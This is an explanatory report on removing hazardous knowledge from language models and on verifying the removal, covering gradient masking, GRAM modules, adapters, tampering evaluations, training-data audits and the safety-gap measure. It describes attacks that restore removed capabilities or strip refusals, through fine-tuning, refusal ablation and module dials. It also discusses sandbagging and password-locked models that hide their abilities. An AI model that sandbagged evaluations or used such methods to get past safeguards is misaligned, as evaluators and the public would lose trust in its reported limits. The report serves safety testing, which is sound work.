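*Beyond Data Filtering* presents a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer. Text labelled as dangerous can change only this reserved part. During training on text labelled as harmless, the training program sets the reserved part to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label goes through ordinary training. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

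The original method usually applied its masks to activations, the numbers passed between layers. This let dangerous text change some weights outside the reserved region and distorted the corrections to other weights. Masking the weights' own gradients avoids both problems.

The main test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The team tried to make biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, removable by reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for it. They compared this method, selective masking, with a weak filter that removed articles classified as biology and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For any given level of general performance, selective masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter,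 but made training on general subjects about 5 or 6% less efficient.

The team then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP project, needed 50 steps. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and the strictly filtered and selectively masked models each needed 350. Sealing therefore resisted relearning about as well as filtering in this test, though the masked model started with slightly worse general performance. When the team allowed for this by fine-tuning filtered models whose training they had cut short, the masked model relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one.

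Selective masking has a clearer advantage when the classifier misses dangerous text. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the largest model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights. Spanish is also far easier to tell from English than weapons biology is from medicine.

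### The design of GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. The team, mostly from the technology company AE Studio and working with Anthropic, calls the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each dangerous subject. The output of the layer is

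h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

The layer's input is *h_in*, and *E₁* is the core, which is always on. Each of *E₂* to *E_N* is a module, and the switch *m* in front of it is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). If the model had one module for virology and another for cybersecurity, a laboratory studying viruses could switch the virology module on and leave the cybersecurity module off.

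The developer sorts the training text into batches by subject. For a virology batch, the developer uses the core and the virology module together to predict the text. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time. For a batch of general text, the developer uses and updates the core, sometimes along with a randomly chosen module, so that general performance does not depend on which modules are on.

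The developer chooses how often the core learns from dangerous text, and the choice involves a trade-off. Anthropic describes the core's weights as frozen when the model trains on such text, but in the main test on real subjects, Roland and colleagues froze them only half the time. In a smaller experiment, always freezing them gave the strongest separation but made the model worse at both general text and the subjects it was meant to keep. Never freezing them improved both, but a brief attack could then restore nearly all of the deleted knowledge. A developer who chooses a frequency between these extremes knowingly lets some dangerous knowledge into the core.

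### Reading the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train an ordinary model of the same size on all the text and record how its loss on each subject falls. For any other model, they find the point at which the ordinary one had the same loss:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to reach this model's loss) ÷ (steps in the ordinary model's full training)

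Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a virology loss of 2.5, having passed 3.0 at step 4,000. If a GRAM model with its virology module deleted has a loss of 3.0, its compute ratio on virology is 4,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the ordinary one, and a higher ratio means it does better. (The researchers fit a smooth curve to the ordinary model's losses and use that in place of the raw readings.)

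A model that has never read a virology paper can still predict much of one, because it knows English and has read other scientific writing. Even perfect filtering therefore leaves the ratio well above zero, so a ratio of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the dangerous knowledge remains. The ratio only compares the model with another of the same size, so a regulator cannot use it to tell whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

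### Tests on real subjects

The first GRAM test again used children's stories, with four removable topics. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel woke to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model had him meet a small alien when the "alien encounters" module was on, and find tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The story was still coherent with the module off, as a filtered model's would be.

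For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private or specialised code. The general text included ordinary scientific papers, so a low virology score could not simply mean that the model had never seen the layout of a paper.

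The team tested five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. On average, GRAM performed close to five separately filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it lost. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as they did. For comparison, the team applied an unlearning method called MaxEnt to the ordinary model, and fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

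That fine-tuning used only 512 passages on each removed subject, about half a million tokens, repeated up to 200 times. This was about 1.3% of the text that had taught the ordinary model the subject. *Deep Ignorance* used far more text in its attack. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker would probably recover part of the knowledge, just as one would from a filtered model. GRAM has therefore matched filtering only against an amateur with a small collection of papers, and nobody has shown how long it would resist a well-funded group.

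The cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core was trained on a large amount of ordinary code. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but it may have had little effect on the model's ability to find flaws in code.

### When half the labels are missing

Every text in those tests had a correct label, which no developer could achieve for a full pretraining collection. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment on models of 400 million weights after removing half the labels. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless and left it in the training data. GRAM trained the model on the same text with the core and all the modules switched on and learning, so that the virology module could learn from unlabelled virology text.

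With every module deleted, GRAM had an average compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. It was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption is again the likely explanation for the lower ratio on the removed subjects, though the team has not confirmed it. This is the best argument for sealing over filtering, because any dangerous material a filter misses trains the weights everyone uses.

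However, the size of the advantage depends on how the labels went missing. The team removed them at random, so the labelled virology papers resembled the unlabelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as discussions in unusual jargon. The module might never learn to absorb material unlike its labelled examples. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question in a blog post about the work. The Wikipedia test of selective masking is somewhat reassuring because it used a real classifier and labels for whole articles.

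### Larger models and the cost of training

The team trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more text for larger models. At every size, GRAM performed similarly to a filtered model that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. Larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the lost subjects and recovered less under fine-tuning.

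Part of the second trend comes from the design of the test, because the attacker always had the same half a million tokens while the training text grew with model size. At 5 billion weights, the attacker's tokens amounted to only about 0.2% of the original material on each subject. The two largest models were also trained only once each, so chance could have affected their results more.

The improvement is also relative. Roland and colleagues point out in their post that the bigger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the capabilities they were supposed to lose. A large sealed model might therefore help an attacker more than a small unsealed one. A falling compute ratio is good evidence that the method keeps working as models grow, but it cannot show that the largest model is below a capability threshold.

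GRAM's main advantage is that it can produce several versions of a model with less training computation. In the main test, filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions, while GRAM produced them all from one run that used the same computation as the ordinary model. Its four modules can be switched on or off separately, which allows 16 combinations, and virology performance held up when the team turned on all four together. But GRAM saves training computation only if a developer wants several versions. A developer who plans to release just one model, without the dangerous knowledge, can filter the data and train once.

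GRAM may also not be ready for commercial use. Roland and colleagues measured loss but did not test the models on tasks. They stopped after pretraining, so they do not know whether turning the model into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation. That later training could, for example, give the core some of the knowledge meant only for a module. Five billion weights is also far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

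### Adapters and passwords

A developer could get a similar result by training a model on filtered data and then adding the dangerous knowledge in a separate component. The usual tool is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The developer would attach a virology adapter for approved users and leave it off for everyone else.

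In the 800-million-weight test, LoRA performed about as well as GRAM and also avoided the need for five training runs. LoRA has an advantage as evidence because the base model exists before anyone trains it on the dangerous text, so an outside tester could examine that model without having to establish that a later deletion had worked. GRAM's core, by contrast, was trained alongside the modules and on some of their text.

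LoRA did worse in two situations. When the team attached all four adapters at once, performance fell on every subject, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together. When half the labels were missing, LoRA had the same 0.85 ratio as filtering, because its base model had been trained on the unlabelled text. The test may also have favoured LoRA, since each adapter had only a small amount of text to learn, and Roland and colleagues suspect that adapters would perform poorly with more.

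A password lock is much weaker than a removable part. The developer trains the model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a secret phrase and to perform badly without it. The lock only suppresses the skill, which isn't held in a separate part that could be deleted. Someone who learned the phrase would have the full capability at once, and someone with the weights could try to fine-tune the lock away, much as the MaxEnt attack used fine-tuning to recover unlearned knowledge. A password may help a company control access to a hosted model, but it is a poor reason to treat the model as lacking the skill.

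### Deleting a module or switching it off

A developer who has sealed a capability in a module can delete the module from the copies it releases, or leave it in and set its switch to zero. Users would see the same behaviour either way, but the choice affects what an attacker or a careless engineer would have to do to restore the capability.

| Arrangement | Where the capability remains | What could bring it back |
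|---|---|---|
| Module deleted before the weights are published | Only in the developer's own full version, if it kept one | Teaching the model the subject again, or stealing the full version |
| Module deleted from public servers and kept on restricted ones | On the restricted servers | Teaching the model again, or gaining access to the restricted servers |
| Module switched off on servers that all customers share | In every copy on those servers | Changing a setting, or stealing any copy |
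| Password lock | In the ordinary weights of every copy | The password, or possibly fine-tuning |

Only deletion makes sense for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded a switched-off module could turn it back on. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dangerous modules before such a release. The evidence on fine-tuning applies directly here, because the attacker has the core and must supply the missing knowledge.

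That evidence has almost no bearing on a switch on a server. Roland and colleagues replaced the on/off switch with a dial and turned it gradually from 0 to 1. The compute ratio on virology rose to about 0.98, while general performance stayed the same. Turning the dial therefore restored nearly all of the capability without any training. A thief who copied the weights from such a server could do the same, however well the core resists fine-tuning. An employee could also restore the capability by giving a customer the wrong permissions, as could a software update that turned every module on by default.

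After training, however, GRAM saves the most money on shared servers, because the company can run one model for everybody. Keeping the modules on separate, restricted servers gives up some of that saving, but it prevents a wrong setting on the public service from exposing the capability. The same is true of adapters, which a company can store apart from the base model.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer who leaves a module in place could watch for strong activity in it as a sign that someone is using the capability. This would help the developer monitor approved users, whose module is on, but it would not protect a stolen copy. The developer would still have to guard the full version, and testing the public version with its module deleted would not show that a service that only switches the module off is safe.

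## Verifying that a capability is gone

A developer who seeks lighter duties because its model lacks a capability has to prove that the capability is absent. A tester can show that it is present by getting the model to explain, for example, how to make a virus more dangerous, but if the tester fails, a more skilled one might still succeed. Testers therefore make stronger and stronger attempts, and the evidence for removal is about as strong as the strongest attempt that failed.

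### Six tests, from weakest to strongest

The tests differ mainly in how far the tester interferes with the model.

| Test | What the tester does | What a low score suggests | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Asks about the subject | Ordinary users will get little help | A refusal or suppression that a better prompt would overcome |
| Few-shot and adversarial prompts | Adds worked examples, or wording designed to draw out an answer | These prompts do not reach the knowledge | A prompt that nobody tried |
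| Perturbed activations | Alters the numbers that pass between the model's layers | The knowledge is not close to the surface | Knowledge that returns with retraining |
| Benign fine-tuning | Trains the model on unrelated text | A customer is unlikely to restore the ability by accident | A deliberate attack |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains the model on the hazardous subject | An attacker would need more text or training than the tester used | A better-equipped attacker |
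| Fine-tuning plus supplied documents | Does the same, then puts relevant papers in the prompt | The model adds little even for a prepared attacker | Better documents or longer training |

Prompting is the easiest method to try. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions before the test question. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues used an introduction that told the model it was reading an answer key checked by experts. They also used programs that search for strings of words or symbols that raise the model's score.

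The tester needs access to the model's weights to perturb its activations. The tester adds a set of numbers to the model's internal calculations and adjusts them until the model answers more of a few dozen sample questions correctly. The tester then applies the same numbers to new questions without changing them. The numbers cannot contain answers to questions that weren't used to adjust them, so any improvement on the new questions comes from knowledge already in the model or from better guessing.

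Other harmless changes besides benign fine-tuning are also worth testing. Che and colleagues deleted the 15% of weights that contributed least, as engineers sometimes do to make a model cheaper to run. They also cite research that found unlearning was brittle when engineers rounded the weights to save memory.

A model that passes one test can fail a weaker one, so a tester cannot run only the last test. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering withstood long fine-tuning but not supplied abstracts, and circuit breaking did the opposite. No model passed the last test, which most closely resembles what a serious attacker would do with an open-weight model.

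### Why tampering gives a more cautious estimate

Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so a tester cannot try them all. The worst answer a tester finds is therefore only a lower limit on how bad the model's answers could be. The researchers propose an approach from structural engineering, where designers make a building strong enough to bear several times its expected load. A tester can likewise attack a model harder than its users could, and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what users might manage.

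The researchers tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, and saved eight versions of the model at different stages of each method. Adding a model released by another team gave them 65 models. They attacked each one in 11 ways, five that used prompts and six that changed its activations or weights.

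The table shows scores on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and the best version from four of the methods. Guessing would score 25%. ELM trains a model to write as though it were unfamiliar with the subject, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so the model learns to withstand them.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
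| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Circuit breaking ranked highest overall for lowering the hazardous-knowledge score while preserving other abilities. A tester who used only prompts would have measured a score of 28% and might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering restored nearly all of it. TAR resisted tampering best, but its model often struggled to write fluently and so had little remaining value.

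Che and colleagues ran two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning, one that changed all the weights and one that trained a small adapter. The better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then contributed its own prompt attack and shared the details only with its staff on the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models.

Recovery could be very fast. For six of the eight methods, one training step on 64 passages raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Those passages came from harmless biology papers, so the model must already have had the hazardous facts.

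Adversarial fine-tuning is better at setting a cautious limit than at predicting which models prompt attacks will succeed against. Benign fine-tuning, deleting weights and perturbing activations tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. A tester who wants both a cautious limit and a prediction needs both kinds of test, neither of which takes much compute. The fine-tuning attacks took a few dozen training steps at most, while the automated searches for prompts ran the model thousands of times.

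The cautious limit is a pattern in the data, not a guarantee. It comes from variants of one fairly small model, and it failed on five of them when the Institute used its own attack. It may also be too strict for a hosted model. If outsiders cannot fine-tune the model that uses circuit breaking, the 28% achieved with prompts reflects their present chances better than the 66%. But people keep inventing new prompts after a model's release, and someone may steal the weights, so a developer who wants to drop a safeguard altogether should have to meet the stricter test.

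Developers of open-weight models have no such excuse. Even so, Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight, did not mention tampering attacks.

### How a test score can mislead

The results above depend on WMDP's biology questions, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models still scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the test.

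Questions that can be answered by clever guessing make removed knowledge look as if it is still there. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the 405 guessable questions and 43% on the rest, while the most strictly filtered model scored 49% and 35%. The filtered model scored 40% on the full test, but much of its margin over random guessing came from the guessable questions.

A cloze test, the version that hides the options, prevents such guessing by scoring each answer separately. For an answer *a* made up of *n* tokens, the score is

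score(a) = (1/n) × [log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ)]

Here *p(a₁)* is the probability the model gives to the first token of the answer after reading the question, *p(a₂)* is the probability of the second token after the first, and so on. Every extra token lowers the total, so dividing by *n* stops the test from favouring short answers.

O'Brien and colleagues had to leave out of their cloze test 197 questions that make no sense without the answer options, such as those with "both A and D" among the answers. The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze test, but somewhat higher on multiple-choice questions, even without the guessable ones. Perturbing the models' activations raised the multiple-choice scores further, but not the cloze scores. The researchers suspect, plausibly, that this attack made the models better at guessing, but a model may also be able to pick out a correct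 answer that it could not produce. That ability would still be of some use to someone choosing between two laboratory methods, so a careful tester would report both scores.

A score can also understate what a model knows. A model that has lost the ability to follow instructions will score about 25% on every subject, including those it knows well. Two of the eight methods in the tampering study, including TAR, damaged the model in roughly this way. A low score on hazardous subjects is therefore informative only if the model still does well on similar questions about harmless subjects.

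O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their filter had removed so many quiz-like documents that the filtered model was unused to multiple-choice questions. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models on almost 99,000 documents of such questions about other subjects. Both improved by only about two points on hazardous biology, and the gap between them remained, which suggests that the filtered model lacked the knowledge.

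Even with these corrections, a quiz does not measure practical help. Che and colleagues compared WMDP scores with scores on the AI Security Institute's separate test of dangerous biological abilities. The correlation was 0.64, so one score accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the other. After the researchers controlled for the WMDP score itself, most of the attack results on WMDP were weak predictors of how a model would do on the Institute's test. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that resists attack on one set of questions will also resist it on another.

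### Abilities that do not show up in tests

A model may also have the knowledge but perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do this, for example by having it show its full ability only when given a password, and a company has a motive to do so if a low score would reduce its duties. A model might also learn to sandbag by accident, if its training led it to behave differently when a prompt resembled a test.

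Adding more questions is a weak defence against a model that deliberately underperforms, since it can get those wrong too. An unusually low score can be a clue, however. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that scores well below the 25% expected from guessing is avoiding the right answers more often than chance would explain, and it could hardly do that without information about which answers are right. This check doesn't catch a model that hides what it knows by answering at random.

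Fine-tuning is better than prompting at bringing out hidden abilities because it changes the weights, with each step making the correct text more probable. If the weights already hold the ability, a little training is usually enough to connect it to the output, whereas a missing ability takes far more training. O'Brien and colleagues cite several experiments, including one on password-locked models, in which fine-tuning on a few examples was particularly effective at bringing out hidden abilities. A tester therefore learns more from how quickly an ability returns than from the first low score.

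### A claim of removal needs a budget

With enough text and training, an attacker can teach a capable model almost any subject, whether or not it knew the subject before. "The capability has been removed" is therefore an incomplete claim until the developer says how much effort it allows for. Let *c(a)* be the cost of an attack *a*, and *s(a)* the model's score on a chosen test afterwards. The quantity of interest is

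R(B) = the highest s(a) among all attacks with c(a) ≤ B

where *B* is the attacker's budget. A developer who claims removal should state a budget, a test and a score, and show that R(B) is unlikely to exceed that score. R(B) can only rise as the budget grows. Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so the best score they reach is a lower limit on R(B), a limitation that O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

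Budgets vary enormously between studies, as the table shows.

| Study | Text the attacker had | Most training applied | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Up to 400 passages, at most 0.2 million tokens | 50 steps | At most 0.4 million |
| Roland and colleagues | 512 passages on each subject, about 0.5 million tokens | 200 passes through the text | About 100 million on each subject |
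| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Wikipedia articles, including biology | 350 steps to restore the sealed knowledge | 92 million on biology |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 24,453 documents, about 150 million tokens | 10,000 steps in two passes | 305 million |

The main text of the study by Che and colleagues describes attacks of up to 16 steps and 128 passages, but the settings in its appendix go up to 50 steps and 400 passages. The table uses the larger figures.

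Comparisons of attackers' budgets depend heavily on the unit. Roland and colleagues' attacker had half a million tokens of text on each subject and ran them through the model up to 200 times. O'Brien and colleagues' attacker processed about 300 million tokens in all, counting repeats. That budget was about 300 times as large in distinct text, but only about three times as large in tokens processed if the smaller collection was repeated 200 times. The amount of distinct text probably matters more to an attacker who has trouble finding hazardous papers, and the amount of computation to one who already has them.

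Steps are no more reliable as a measure of attack size. Each step covered about 260,000 tokens of biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*, about 30,000 tokens in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, and at most about 4,000 in the longest attacks by Che and colleagues. A developer's claim of resistance to "thousands of steps" could therefore refer to a small attack.

The budget should also include the amount of trial and error. O'Brien and colleagues plotted the average of four fine-tuning runs, with a band for the spread, but an attacker would keep the best of the four. They also mention work by Wallace and others in 2025 that reported extensive fine-tuning attacks without giving the number of examples or steps, so a reader cannot tell what the result rules out.

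*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing open-weight models, gives a reason to distrust developers' own figures. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. The toolkit applied nine attacks to 21 models in the same way, and most of the defences added after pretraining resisted them poorly. The 10,000-step result for data filtering also comes from the team that built the filter, but that team has published its models, so others can check the result.

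Any model will eventually relearn removed knowledge with enough training, so the tester needs to compare the treated model with another, ideally a similar one that was never trained on the subject. If the treated model regains the knowledge much faster than the comparison model learns it, some of the knowledge was still there. If the two improve at the same rate, removal has done about as much as it can, and the remaining protection is the effort needed to teach a model from scratch. A regulator still has to decide whether that effort would stop the people the duty is meant to guard against.

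### Auditing the training data

No test of the model settles whether a capability is gone, so evidence about how the developer made the model is also useful. An auditor could start with the training data, but reading a random sample of it would help very little.

O'Brien and colleagues' main pretraining collection contains about 410 million documents. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 of them at random and finds nothing hazardous. By a standard statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that the hazardous share is below three divided by the sample size, or 0.1%. The collection could still contain up to about 410,000 hazardous documents, nearly 17 times as many as the team used in its attack. To lower that limit to the number used in the attack, the auditor would have to read about 50,000 documents and find nothing hazardous.

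A targeted search makes better use of the auditor's time. The auditor can look for hazardous papers from a private list, then read the documents that only just passed the filter. The search has to cover everything the model learned from, including later fine-tuning data and any text written by another model that had the capability.

The auditor also has to know that the developer trained the model on the data it handed over. One way to check, called proof of learning, is to repeat part of the training. The developer keeps a log of saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, together with the data and settings used between them. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the logged data with the same settings, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a similar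 check in which inspectors re-run some of a data centre's declared work.

Suppose the log divides training into 1,000 segments and the developer used undeclared text in 50 of them. An auditor who receives the log and then picks 50 segments at random to re-run has about a 93% chance of including at least one of the false ones. Re-running 50 segments takes 5% of the original computation. For one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that would be about six hours on the 128 processors that trained it, but for a leading commercial model it would be very expensive.

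But hazardous text can fit into a much smaller part of the training. In Roland and colleagues' main test, each removable subject took up only about 0.25% of the training text. If a developer put that much into three segments, the same auditor would have only a 14% chance of choosing one of them. Partial re-running is therefore better at catching a developer who lied about much of the data than one who added a small amount of text in a few segments.

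### Why the weights cannot prove what went into them

Researchers first described a deeper problem with the audit in work on privacy. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, so a company may have to show that its model has "unlearned" someone's records. Many researchers judged success by whether the model's weights matched those of a model that had never seen the records. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that this test cannot work, because training can reach the same weights with or without the data.

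The reason is that at each step, the training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce the same average. If the two examples in one batch would change a weight by 3 and 1, and the two in another would change it by 2.5 and 1.5, both batches change it by 2. Someone who sees only the new weight can't tell which batch the developer used.

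A real model has many weights, so an exact match is harder to find. But the same training step gives slightly different results on different hardware, and an auditor has to allow for this. The auditor accepts a step in the log if

d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where *wᵢ* and *wᵢ₊₁* are the weights before and after the step, *xᵢ* is the batch the developer says it used, *g* is the training procedure, *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. A dishonest developer only has to find a harmless batch that passes this check. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that it is possible for the usual method of training under realistic assumptions, and report that it also worked in experiments on standard models and datasets.

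A developer could train a model on unwanted data and later claim never to have used it by altering the training log, the record kept during training. The developer would replace the batches that contained the unwanted data with others that appear to produce the same model. Someone who stole the finished model would find it hard to fake the whole log, but the developer already has a genuine one and needs to change only those batches.

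Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can inspect that procedure. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a program produces evidence that it ran as described. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that auditors generally cannot check definitions of unlearning based on retraining, but it proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs. For a dangerous capability, a test of outputs alone would have the same weakness as any prompt test, because the outputs may change after a little fine-tuning.

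The forging result weakens safety claims less than privacy claims, because a regulator worried about biological weapons cares whether the model can help make one, while a person who wants their records erased cares whether the company used them. If harmless documents would produce the same weights, they would also produce the same capability, and fine-tuning tests would reveal as much about it as before. Forging may also be harder when the developer has to replace a whole subject instead of a few records, although Thudi and colleagues did not set out to test that. Their argument mainly shows that a clean training log cannot replace tests of the finished model.

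The training data log can still help show that a capability is absent. A low score after fine-tuning may only mean that the tester chose poor settings. If a credible audit also finds almost no virology in the training data, that is a good explanation for the low score and makes a hidden ability much less likely. Unlearning leaves no comparable evidence, because the log of an unlearned model shows that it did learn the subject.

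### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A developer could pass every test with one model and then offer customers another, by mistake or on purpose. This is easy to detect for an open-weight model. The tester computes a hash of the tested file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and anyone who downloads the public copy can compare its hash with the tester's.

A hosted model is harder to verify because outsiders never see its weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. The developer would then show that the same weights and code run on its public servers. They expect basic versions of this to be available soon, but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government.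 They were writing about treaties between rival states. A national regulator checking a company may be able to rely on their simpler idea, which is that inspectors with physical access to a data centre can often do without the more advanced technology.

The tester's fingerprint must cover the weights, the switch settings, who can change those settings, and which tools the public version can use. If a company seals a capability in a module and switches it off, the weights are identical whether the switch is on or off. A company could also add a search engine to a filtered model without changing the weights.

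### Keeping or deleting the full version

A regulator can learn nothing about other copies from even perfect evidence about the public model. Developers who filter training data can avoid creating a version with the dangerous capability, but in practice they often create one anyway, because they train an unfiltered model to measure the filter's effect by comparison, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

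A developer may offer to delete the full version, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem". The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also spreads many copies of the weights over many processors and saves numerous checkpoints. Even with a tamper-proof log, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer's own staff could do this more easily than an outsider.

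Barnett writes about models so dangerous that rival governments would demand proof of their destruction. He recommends monitoring any developer that has trained one and watching for attempts to move the weights, but notes that someone may have copied them before the monitoring began. A regulator dealing with a less dangerous model could accept weaker evidence, such as deletion records, staff interviews and a search of the company's storage. That evidence helps the regulator judge the company's honesty and competence, but it cannot show that no copy exists.

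Regulators are therefore safer basing a decision on custody of the full version than on its deletion. If the company admits to having a full version, inspectors can check where it is, who has access and whether the access records are complete. If the company claims to have deleted it, a regulator can still ask how well the company protected it before then, and should be slow to drop duties that guard against theft.

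### Who could do the checking

Any researcher with an account can test a model with plain questions, adversarial prompts and supplied documents. Fine-tuning the model through a company's service also tests how the company screens training examples. Perturbing activations and fine-tuning without restrictions require access to the weights. An open-weight model needs these tests before release, when only the developer can grant that access.

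Outside testers could work under supervision on the developer's machines, without taking the weights away, and with the right to choose their own training text and settings. Data auditors need access to the full collection, the filter's decisions and the training log, which a company will probably share only under a contract or a legal order. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim. Employees may know about an undeclared dataset or a forgotten checkpoint that no technical test would find. Barnett also suggests resident inspectors, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

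The tester should have no stake in the result and should keep some of the tests secret. A developer who knows the tests can train a model to fail particular questions or resist a particular attack. The tampering study set a good precedent, because the AI Security Institute kept its attack secret from the people building the defences. Government institutes may also be able to hold hazardous documents that a university or private auditor could not safely keep.

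If adversarial fine-tuning succeeds on a powerful model, the tester has made a dangerous copy and must then protect or delete it like any other full version. Harmless substitutes such as those in the WMDP papers reduce this risk, but they provide less evidence about whether the model could help with a real weapon.

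## Estimating the risk that remains

A regulator cannot tell from test scores how much harm a model could still help someone cause. One model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it, while another may answer every question but get most of them wrong. Even if an attacker could restore a capability for fifty dollars, it might add little to what they could find with a search engine. An estimate of residual risk therefore has to consider the model's knowledge together with how readily it answers, what an attacker would pay to restore any missing capability, and what they could have done without the model.

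### Knowledge multiplied by compliance

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put knowledge and readiness to answer into a single figure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it tries to answer. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, would have preferred to use realistic weapons questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be dangerous. Instead, they had a language model write the requests, 283 of which were about biological weapons, and used an automated judge to spot refusals.

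The team then stripped the safeguards from models in two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One method was to fine-tune a model on only 51 harmful requests paired with helpful replies. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training. It finds the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and removes it from the weights. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the stripped model and the original. The table gives the team's biology results for Llama models stripped by fine-tuning, along with the gap calculated from those results.

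| Model size (weights) | Accuracy of the original | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

The gap widens with model size, except for a dip at 70 billion weights, where the original model already complied with 18% of the requests. Most of the original Llama models score close to zero regardless of size, so a tester who examined only the released versions would miss the trend.

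Stripping the safeguards hardly changed the models' accuracy. The safeguards had made the models refuse more often but left their knowledge intact. The team did not test models protected by filtering or unlearning, where tampering would mainly change accuracy.

The formula also assumes that a model handles dangerous requests as well as it handles mild quiz questions, so it overstates the danger if the model is worse at the dangerous ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It also ignores damage to the model. Fine-tuning on the harmful requests cut the 8-billion-weight model's score on harmless trivia from 93% to 70%, while refusal ablation left it at 92%.

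### Three invented models

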